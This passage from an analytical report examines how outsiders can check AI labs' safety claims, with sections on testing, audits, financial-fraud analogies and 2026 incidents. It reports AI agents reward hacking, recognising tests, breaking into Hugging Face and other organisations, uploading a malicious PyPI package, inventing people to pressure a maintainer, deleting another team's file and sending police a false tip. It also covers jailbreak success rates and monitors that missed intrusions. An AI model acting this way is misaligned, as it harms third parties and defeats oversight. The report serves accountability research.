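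Both sides were reading the same public documents, which settle only part of the dispute. They show that OpenAI published its explanation of the rule at the same time as the model the rule applied to. The Midas Project argued that a company should clear up an ambiguity before the release, which seems right whichever reading is correct. Otherwise the company interprets its own promise when it has the most to lose from a strict interpretation. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, disputed that there was any ambiguity, though neither he nor OpenAI is a neutral judge.

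If OpenAI's reading is correct, the case depends on whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI based its answer on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, and has said it has no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reason for doubt, but a benchmark lead does not show that a model would meet OpenAI's threshold. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, the case depends on which safeguards were running on the day of the release. OpenAI's records would show this, but the public documents do not.

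The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. No public ruling or penalty appears to have followed, so the accusation remains unresolved.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. The law makes a contradiction between two company documents more serious, but it may also lead companies to write vague plans, because a precise promise is easier to break. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute already complain that safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and do not make clear who decides.

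### Eleven months without the filters

Anthropic's admission in August 2026 that its biological-weapons filters had not covered contractors is a hard test for this method. The lapse began in May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards. It affected the platforms where contractors talk to the models and give feedback on their answers. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had this access and had generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

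The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so Anthropic could not have found the problem in its records of flagged conversations and would have had to go back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic conceded that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of those vendors.

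An outsider almost certainly could not have discovered this from public documents. Anthropic's framework and its system cards both describe how the safeguards were supposed to work, but neither records which traffic passed through the filters. Someone who tried the public version of the model would have found working filters and might reasonably have concluded that Anthropic's claim was true.

The scorecards did not reveal the problem either. Wan and colleagues scored Anthropic in 2025, while the filters were off for contractors, and listed it as one of only three companies that published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Experts grading for the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest overall grade in July 2026, a month before the disclosure. Both groups followed their own rules correctly, but they were assessing what Anthropic had published, which did not mention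 the gap.

Anthropic's previous risk report, published in February 2026, about nine months into the lapse, did not help. In the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic changed its February rating from "very low" to "low", which Mowshowitz took as a sign that there might be further errors. Readers can now compare the two reports, but too late for the comparison to make a difference.

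The fuller record here was the transcripts, which Anthropic held. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams, working on the same platforms, had produced 757 of them. Of the remaining 440, all but 62 were deliberate attempts to provoke the model for testing. An outsider can check that arithmetic but not how many dangerous conversations Claude Sonnet 5 missed. Turner's team could compare the drug companies' articles with a regulator's verdict, whereas here the company that had the lapse also ran the search and wrote the only account of it.

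The contractors were the people outside the company most likely to notice. One might have asked a question that the public model would refuse and been surprised to get an answer. But the contractor's report would have been a tip from someone with access, not something a reader could find by comparing documents.

Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for revealing a lot that it did not have to. A lab that had the same problem and said nothing would have left no contradiction to find, and could look safer as a result. KQED made a similar point in July 2026 about AI models that break out of their test environments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed such failures, but other developers may have had them too.

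## Testing released models from outside

For decades, any laboratory with a smoking machine could check how much tar a cigarette produced. The US Federal Trade Commission's method required the machine to take one two-second, 35-millilitre puff a minute until the cigarette reached a set butt length. Kozlowski, O'Connor and Sweeney (2001), in *Cigarette Design*, report that by this measure, average tar in American cigarettes fell from 21.6 milligrams in 1968 to 12.0 in 1997. Manufacturers sold the lower-tar brands as "light" and "ultra-light".

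People smoke differently from the machine. Across 32 studies, smokers took a 43-millilitre puff every 34 seconds on average. Many light cigarettes had tiny holes in the filter that mixed air into the smoke, and smokers often covered them with their lips or fingers without knowing they were there. When researchers blocked half the holes on a 4-milligram cigarette, the machine's tar reading rose by 60%, and when they blocked all of them, it rose by 186%, to 12.6 milligrams. More than half of the used light and ultra-light filters that researchers collected showed signs of blocking.

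The effect of covering the holes varied by brand and by test. It did not change how much carbon monoxide smokers took in from Marlboro Lights, the best-selling brand. Industry scientists found that blocking half the holes on an ultra-light cigarette raised its tar by only 27%, compared with 63% in an earlier Canadian study. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that the industry's gentler puffs or its choice of cigarettes may explain the difference.

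Their chapter appears in the National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields* (Monograph 13, 2001). It concludes from internal tobacco company documents that manufacturers designed cigarettes to score low on the machine while giving smokers much more. The machine's readings were accurate and repeatable, but they did not measure what smokers inhaled. Measured tar fell by over 60% in fifty years, yet the monograph found no good evidence that the new designs had made smoking less deadly.

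Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in emissions by testing cars on the road as well as in the laboratory, and Volkswagen admitted the deception after regulators demanded an explanation.

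### What outsiders have measured

Anyone with an account can give a released AI model the same tasks many times and count how often it refuses, invents facts, cheats or helps with something harmful. This is black-box testing, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, without access to its weights, training data or internal records.

What testers count can decide which model looks better. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions when they were unsure, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far fewer and invented more answers, according to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests*. Claude therefore looks better when testers count only invented answers, but worse when they count only refusals.

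The broadest recent set of outside tests is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, or getting credit for a task by cheating. Gray Swan gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, recorded the share of runs in which each model cheated, and averaged the results across scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios covered 11 software environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one run, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

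| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

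The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but small gaps may be. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. A single scenario can also affect a score a great deal, because there are only 25. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this means outsiders can't judge whether the scenarios are fair. The company pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks are its customers.

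The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also found cheating when it used an AI monitor to look for banned shortcuts in its cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, based on 475 runs per model. If the runs were independent, sampling error is about two to three percentage points either way, so the difference between those two models is probably real, but the one between GPT-5.5 (11.4%) and GPT-5.6-Sol (12.6%) may not be. The institute calls its figures lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

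Test results depend heavily on how closely the tester checks them. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 transcripts. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, which left a success rate of 26.1% without cheating. The strictest instructions cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5% but raised it in four models.

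By contrast, the US standards institute, NIST, had found cheating in 0.3% of its logs from a cybersecurity benchmark called Cybench. NIST had collected those logs for other purposes, and it warned that it might have missed cases. The two rates come from different models and conditions, and Kouremetis's 37.1% is a share of passes only, so they do not show that cheating became a hundred times more common.

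### Getting past the safeguards

Gray Swan also found that single attempts to get help with biological weapons got past the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9% of the time and those of Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% of the time. These figures understate a persistent person's chance of getting through. If attempts on Astra were independent, the chance that at least one of twenty would succeed is 1 − 0.971²⁰, or about 44%. Real attempts are not independent, since a safeguard that stops one request will often stop similar ones, but Gray Swan found that safeguards weakened under sustained pressure. An answer that gets past the safeguards may also be wrong or no help in building a weapon.

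The tester's skill also matters. In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models to try to break them, and succeeded in 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded even once. A journalist who spends an afternoon trying to break a model may lose their account, and if they fail, they have learned very little about what an expert could do.

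### Reproducing a lab's number

When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it reported that the model solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the test, ran the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch AI said OpenAI might have used more computing power, a better set-up or a different selection of the problems. OpenAI had also tuned the released version for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's figure may well have been accurate for the model it tested, but it was a poor guide to how the released model performed.

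In early 2025, Hugging Face successfully reproduced the MATH-500 mathematics test scores that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had reported for the smaller models released alongside its R1 model. Hugging Face's scores were within about one to three standard deviations of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek had published the weights, so Hugging Face could be sure it was testing the same models.

Both of these checks concerned mathematics. Safety scores are harder to reproduce because labs seldom publish the code and prompts for their risk tests.

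Two testers can ask a model the same questions and get different results if they use different harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that in the UK institute's cybersecurity tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. A low score from an outsider with little money is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

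A reproducible score can also mislead. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. After human reviewers removed successes that involved cheating, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Someone who repeated the test without reading the transcripts might have confirmed the higher number. Kouremetis raises the same concern about Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reported a score of nearly 100% on Cybench without an audit for cheating. The cheating Kouremetis found elsewhere is a reason to question that score but does not refute it.

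### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester runs a model *n* times and sees no failures. The true failure rate, *p*, may still be above zero. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, a model that people use ten million times would fail 10,000 times. A tester would need about 30,000 clean runs to support a claim that the model fails in fewer than 0.01% of uses, and about three million to support a claim of fewer than one failure in a million uses.

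The bound holds only if the tester notices every failure. If the scoring method detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 6 ÷ *n*.

It also assumes that the runs are a random sample of the situations that matter. Running one prompt 3,000 times gives a lot of information about how the model responds to that prompt, but little about how it responds to others. A model that never cheated in Gray Swan's 25 scenarios could still cheat in about 11% of scenarios of that kind, however many times Gray Swan repeated each one. The assumption fails altogether for deliberate misuse, because an attacker looks for the rare request that works.

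How often an agent cheats can also depend on the agents it works with. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents built on six frontier models. When the shared record of teammates' work was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat in the record, 94% cheated if it had been accepted and 34% if an AI reviewer had rejected it. The effect of seeing an accepted cheat carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of those agents cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record. A rate that a tester measures on one agent working alone may therefore be far too low for a team.

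### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which may change how it behaves. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and co-authors gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use, and asked which were from tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

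A model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted, and it may not act on what it notices. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested GPT-5.5 for both behaviours in 2026. It created situations in which the model understood that high scores might lead the company to block its release or remove some of its abilities. GPT-5.5 did not lower its scores, and answered between 99.6% and 100% of the questions correctly. But its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of these samples, compared with 0% of the comparison samples.

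The result is reassuring about deliberate underperformance, but less so than the scores alone would be, because a model that suspects its honesty is being tested may be honest for that reason. Apollo could see the suspicion only because OpenAI gave it access to the model's reasoning. A tester with only the answers would have recorded a nearly perfect score and had no reason to doubt it.

Evaluation awareness also weakens the statistical evidence from testing. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, then a million clean runs on tests it recognised put no upper limit on how often it fails in ordinary use. Keeping the test items secret does not solve this, because a model can recognise an unfamiliar test by its style. Testers can make their tasks more realistic, but the most direct evidence of ordinary behaviour is the record of what the model did for real users, and labs and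 their customers hold most of those records.

### When the tested version is not the one in use

An outsider's result applies to a model as it was on the day of the test. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from others fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its programming answers that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%, partly because the newer version added formatting around the code. The comparison was possible because OpenAI had labelled the two versions by date.

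Without such labels, testers have to infer from a model's answers whether it has changed. In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and found that the answers from 11 of them differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published. Claude and GPT-6 have no public weights, so a tester would need to save a large set of answers and repeat the same questions later. That could show that something had changed, but not whether the lab had altered the model, its instructions or a filter.

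Filters complicate outside testing even when the system being tested doesn't change. When a public model refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate classifier that blocked the exchange. The model's own refusals protect people wherever the lab uses the model, while the classifier protects them only where it is running. Anthropic's contractor platforms ran without such a classifier for eleven months.

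Labs switch off safeguards in some of their own tests. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" when its agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Anthropic's models also ran without the public versions' monitoring and classifiers when they gained access to three companies' systems. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, concluded that the evaluations labs publish may not represent the settings where the models actually run. Outside tests of the public version may not represent those settings either.

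The public cannot test internal models such as Anthropic's Model 2. Results for a released model may suggest how its unreleased successor would behave, but the table of cheating rates gives little reason to rely on such predictions. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, so either rate would have been a poor estimate of the other.

### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

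*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and co-authors, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit requires more than querying a system and observing its outputs. Testers limited to this access can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so they may miss failures that occur in unusual conditions. They cannot examine the parts of a system separately, which makes it hard to tell a safe model from an unsafe one behind a good filter. They also learn little about why a failure happened, and a model's explanation of its own answer may be wrong.

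Casper and co-authors therefore want auditors to have two further kinds of access. White-box access would let auditors examine a model's weights and internal activity, and retrain it to see whether a dangerous ability is hidden rather than absent. Outside-the-box access would let them see training data, documentation and the lab's own test results. Labs worry that such access could expose their secrets or let someone steal the weights. Casper and co-authors propose secure facilities, controlled remote access and legal agreements to reduce that risk.

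In 2025, Anthropic ran a small but direct test of Casper and co-authors' argument. Its researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. This supports the argument, but one failed team is little evidence, and the experiment does not show whether that team failed mainly because it lacked the weights or because it lacked the data.

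In another 2025 study, Zora Che, Casper and co-authors tested methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. They could undo even the best of these methods with 16 or fewer steps of retraining. A tester who could only ask the model questions might have concluded that the knowledge was gone, when the model had only stopped showing it.

The argument applies to audits meant to give assurance. It applies much less to tests that look for failures, because a documented failure is real even if the tester knew little about the model. Gray Swan did not need Google's weights to show that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats often. White-box access would also leave some questions open, because nobody can yet reliably read a model's intentions from its weights.

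### Proving which model answered

Cryptography could solve the narrower problem of confirming which model a tester is querying. A lab would first publish a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that ties it to specific model weights without revealing them. It would then supply a mathematical proof with each answer, showing that those weights produced the answer from the tester's input. Anyone could check the proof without learning the weights.

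The main obstacle is the computing time each proof takes. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang built a system that could prove in under 15 minutes that an answer came from a particular model with 13 billion weights. That is far too slow for every message in a chat service, but a lab could later prove a random sample of answers, provided it could not predict which ones a tester would choose.

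Such proofs would let testers detect when a lab swaps one model for another without saying so. If Anthropic put a model's fingerprint in its system card, a tester could confirm that the public service was running that model. In the FrontierMath case, fingerprints for both versions of o3 would have shown at once that Epoch AI and OpenAI had tested different models.

A proof of this kind would not show that the lab's tests were sound or that the model was safe. It would cover filters and hidden instructions only if the lab had included them in the commitment, and it would reveal nothing about models the lab had not released. It would also not rule out evaluation awareness, because the same weights can behave well in a test and badly elsewhere. Volkswagen's cars had the same engine and software in the laboratory as on the road, but they polluted more on the road.

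## Evidence held by other companies, markets and victims

Many claims, if true, must show up in someone else's records. If a fund bought options, someone sold them. If a company has €1.9 billion in a bank, the bank can confirm it. If an AI lab keeps its test models off the internet, no other company should find those models in its systems. An outside investigator can work out what records a true claim would have produced and ask whoever would hold them. In two large financial frauds, outsiders did this years before the authorities accepted their findings.

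### Madoff's missing options

Bernard Madoff ran a New York investment business that reported gains of about 1% a month and almost never a loss. Madoff said he bought shares from the S&P 100, an index of large American companies, and protected them with put options, contracts that pay out when the index falls. Around the end of 1999, a Boston investment firm asked its options specialist, Harry Markopolos, to reproduce the results. He failed and concluded that it was impossible.

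In a 2005 memo to the SEC, Markopolos compared the number of S&P 100 put options Madoff would have needed with the number in existence. Madoff did not publish how much money he managed, so Markopolos estimated it at $20 billion to $50 billion, based on the funds that passed clients' money to Madoff. The index stood near 570 and each contract covered 100 times its value, so one put protected about $57,000 of shares. Protecting even $20 billion would have required roughly 350,000 contracts, which by Markopolos's estimate was more than all the S&P 100 puts in existence.

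Madoff could have bought the options privately from banks. Markopolos asked senior derivatives traders, who said they did no such business with him, and argued that the private market for these options could not be larger than the public one. His inference required a strategy specific enough to check, a cautious estimate of its size and a complete count of the market, but no document from Madoff's office. It showed that the returns did not come from the stated strategy, but not where they came from. Markopolos considered whether Madoff was illegally trading ahead of his brokerage customers, but thought it much more likely that he was paying old investors with new investors' money.

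Markopolos first approached the SEC about Madoff in 2000 and was still writing to it in 2008. Madoff confessed that December, after withdrawals during the financial crisis exhausted the money. His clients' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist.

The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations, but had never checked his trades with an independent party. Staff once drafted a letter requesting trading data but didn't send it because the data would take too long to review. They later learned that Madoff had reported no options positions on a date they had asked about, and did not pursue it. Many of them were inexperienced and impressed by Madoff's reputation. They also distrusted Markopolos, who was a competitor and not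 an insider. Madoff told Kotz that when he gave investigators his account number at the central securities depository in 2006, he expected one phone call to expose his fraud.

### Wirecard's partners

Wirecard was a German payments company that joined the country's main share index in 2018. Dan McCrum of the *Financial Times* had been writing about oddities in its accounts since 2015. Much of its profit supposedly came from commissions paid by partner companies in Asia and the Middle East, which handled payments where Wirecard had no licence.

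Partners with that much business should have had offices and customers. In 2019 McCrum's colleague Stefania Palma looked for some of these partners in the Philippines. One address was the home of a retired seaman and his family, and at another she found a coach company. Later that year the newspaper obtained a list of 34 customers attributed to a partner in Dubai, and 15 of them said they had never heard of that partner.

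None of these findings was conclusive on its own, because a payments business can run from servers elsewhere and customers may know a processor by another name. But these innocent explanations became harder to believe as the failures accumulated. The reporters also needed names and addresses that Wirecard did not publish, and got some of them from leaked documents.

BaFin, the German financial regulator, acted first against Wirecard's critics. In February 2019 it banned new bets against the company's shares for two months, and in April it filed a criminal complaint against McCrum, Palma and several short sellers for suspected market manipulation. BaFin classed Wirecard as a technology company, so it directly supervised only the group's bank. A small private panel was responsible for examining the accounts, and it gave the case largely to one employee.

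Wirecard eventually hired the accounting firm KPMG to clear its name, but KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify the partner business. In June, two Philippine banks said that documents showing €1.9 billion in Wirecard's accounts were false. Wirecard conceded that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency days later. The *Financial Times* reported that Wirecard's regular auditor, EY, had for years relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee and had not checked directly with the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the cash. As with Madoff, the decisive evidence was a third party's answer to a simple question, but reporters could not have got that answer themselves because a bank will not discuss a customer's balance with a newspaper.

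### The AI incidents of 2026

Four sets of incidents in 2026 left traces in the records of companies and people outside the labs.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | Claims it tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face | Test models cannot reach the internet, and monitoring would catch them if they did |
| Claude models broke into other organisations | From January | Anthropic, months later | The same two claims |
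| AI agents targeted real people during a UK AISI test | 25–28 July | UK AISI, while a programmer separately rejected the agents' code | Claude Mythos 5 behaves safely, and the tester's monitoring works |
| A Claude model sent police a false tip | 18 July | Anthropic, months later | Anthropic monitors its internal use of models |

### The intruder at Hugging Face

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* on 16 July 2026. The company had caught an autonomous AI agent in its systems, reconstructed the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events and reported it to the police, but did not know which model was behind it. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's chief science officer, Thomas Wolf, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the intruder browsed cybersecurity datasets and ignored anything a criminal could sell, which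 was one clue to its identity.

OpenAI did not know who had broken into Hugging Face when it contacted the company on 17 July, as an ordinary customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on 19 July led its staff to files that agents had left in an outside storage account. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI told Hugging Face about them the next day. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies identified the intruder by matching their records, because neither company's records were enough on their own.

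Those records refute the claim that OpenAI's test environment kept its models isolated. They also cast doubt on OpenAI's first account of its monitoring. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The technical report shows that the alert came three days after Hugging Face's disclosure and concerned activity on OpenAI's own network that played no part in the break-in.

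In *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, The Record questioned whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis. The later timeline suggests that it might have, because an alert with a separate cause led staff to the stolen credentials. But this happened a week after the intrusion, and the timeline is OpenAI's own. The Record also noted that the companies' first accounts of the attack differed materially. OpenAI's August report includes the entry route Hugging Face had described, which resolves most of the discrepancy.

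The victim's records covered only a small part of the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses events that Hugging Face could not have learned about from its logs. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced another alert to the same cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue. OpenAI took the affected system offline on 5 July after an outage, then resumed testing on 7 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that some details are still missing, including the instructions OpenAI gave the agents.

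The legal news service Out-Law reported that some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off powerful models. Hugging Face's disclosure is good evidence against that, because the company went to the police and the public before it knew whose model was involved.

### Anthropic's four intrusions

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the first scan began on 23 July and found all three intrusions by the next day. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

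In part of one incident, a Claude model uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. PyPI therefore had a record of the upload, but apparently nobody connected it with an AI lab.

The first scan missed the fourth intrusion, which dated from January. The first stage of the wider search that followed looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed only about 2% of the 481 million transcripts to Claude for review. Claude could not find any intrusion in the transcripts that this stage filtered out, and outsiders cannot tell how many intrusions, if any, the search missed.

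Victims' records could help to measure what share of intrusions a lab's search finds. Suppose companies had independently reported 20 intrusions and the lab's search found 15 of them. The search would appear to catch about three-quarters of all intrusions, but that estimate would be too high if the intrusions victims notice are also the easiest for the lab to find. No such list exists for Anthropic, and the victims it first contacted had reported nothing that its results could be compared with.

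Once Anthropic had told the victims where to look, they could check whether a break-in had occurred, but not why the model did it. Anthropic's own explanation changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they had no internet access and seemed to believe the real systems were part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the PyPI incident with stronger hints that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

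Anthropic published the PyPI transcript, so outsiders can now dispute its reading of that case. It has also agreed to let METR investigate all four cases. But the public has to trust Anthropic's tests of whether newer safeguards would have stopped the intrusions. According to those tests, one set of new monitors would have missed the PyPI incident because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the setting as simulated.

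Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the clearest reason for the delay in finding the intrusions. The company's work on monitoring its own agents had left out tests, especially those run in other organisations' environments. It generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts from these tests, and only after the tests had ended.

### The UK institute's own test

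AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests that the institute itself ran on two labs' models. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving its research systems through a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the tests within an hour and found that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

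Several parties could confirm parts of this account. The institute had the transcripts, the programmer had dealt with the agent, and GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its rules. The institute and GitHub then sensibly removed what the agent had left behind, so the public can no longer examine those traces in their original location.

The evidence is stronger on what happened than on how often it would happen. Based on the figures, Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). Some later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs influenced one another and these percentages are not reliable rates for the two models.

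The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, so the incident did not test whether a lab could contain its models. It had also switched off the labs' cybersecurity filters, so the results are weak evidence of how the public versions would behave. They are still evidence against any broad claim that Mythos 5 would stay within its task without those filters. The incident also exposed a weakness at the institute, which had no live monitoring of the test. Its general security systems raised the alarm three days after the behaviour began.

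### A tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about a case. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the site's records, listed as spam that had never reached them.

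The police could confirm that the tip existed and what had happened to it. Without Anthropic's message, they would have had no reason to distinguish it from other spam. The delay shows that Anthropic's monitoring either did not cover this activity or did not alert the right people quickly.

A false tip does not contradict Anthropic's statement that its search of 481 million transcripts found no more intrusions of similar severity, because a false tip is not an intrusion. But a search for one type of failure can find nothing while another type goes unreported.

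### Failures that never reach an outsider

*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the public knows about the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman and Hadfield support a bill in the US Congress that would license independent organisations to verify labs' safety. Their argument holds for Anthropic's intrusions, which the first victims the company contacted had not noticed. It is too strong for the Hugging Face case, because the victim published first and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. A police inquiry might have led to OpenAI, though perhaps not soon.

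Outsiders can hold evidence of a failure only if it affects them. In the same month as the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of one of the company's own research clusters. The public knows about this only from OpenAI. A badly designed safety test, or a monitor that nobody checks, may leave no evidence outside the company.

The known incidents are a skewed sample. Break-ins appear often because they happen on other people's computers, and they may not be the most common or most dangerous failures inside labs. If a lab does not appear in anyone else's records, it may have contained its models well, or its victims may not have noticed.

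### Satellite images, power and chips

Data centres are hard to hide, and Epoch AI estimates their capacity from satellite images and permits, partly by measuring the cooling equipment on the roofs and grounds. Electricity supply gives another estimate. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, a site with 100 megawatts can run roughly 70,000 chips. Chip sales give only a rough estimate, because Nvidia's accounts show how much of its revenue comes from its largest customers without naming them, and labs rent many of their chips from cloud companies.

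Evidence from outside a company can expose a false statement about a site. In 2025 the mayor of Memphis said that xAI was running only 15 gas turbines at its data centre there, the number in its permit application. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, had the site photographed from the air and counted 35. A heat-sensing camera showed that at least 33 were giving off heat.

That dispute was about air pollution, which depends directly on how many turbines are running. Most AI safety claims have no comparable physical sign. A data centre looks the same from above whether its chips are testing a model for dangerous abilities or training the next one, and whether the monitoring software is on or off. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Satellite images could help estimate that total, but they could not show how much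 of it the team received.

A promise to stop training is closer to something outsiders could check. OpenAI said that on 25 July it had halted all work on the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, and it paused training again in September after another escape, as Gioino reports. If a lab shut down an entire site, power records or heat images might show the drop in electricity use. But a lab that pauses one model can switch the chips to other work within hours, so power use would barely change.

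## Legal risks for researchers and journalists who investigate

People who test a model usually need an account with the lab, unlike the photographer who recorded xAI's turbines from the air. To open an account, they must accept the lab's terms of service. Breaking those terms is a breach of contract but not in itself a crime. The lab can respond at once by closing the account.

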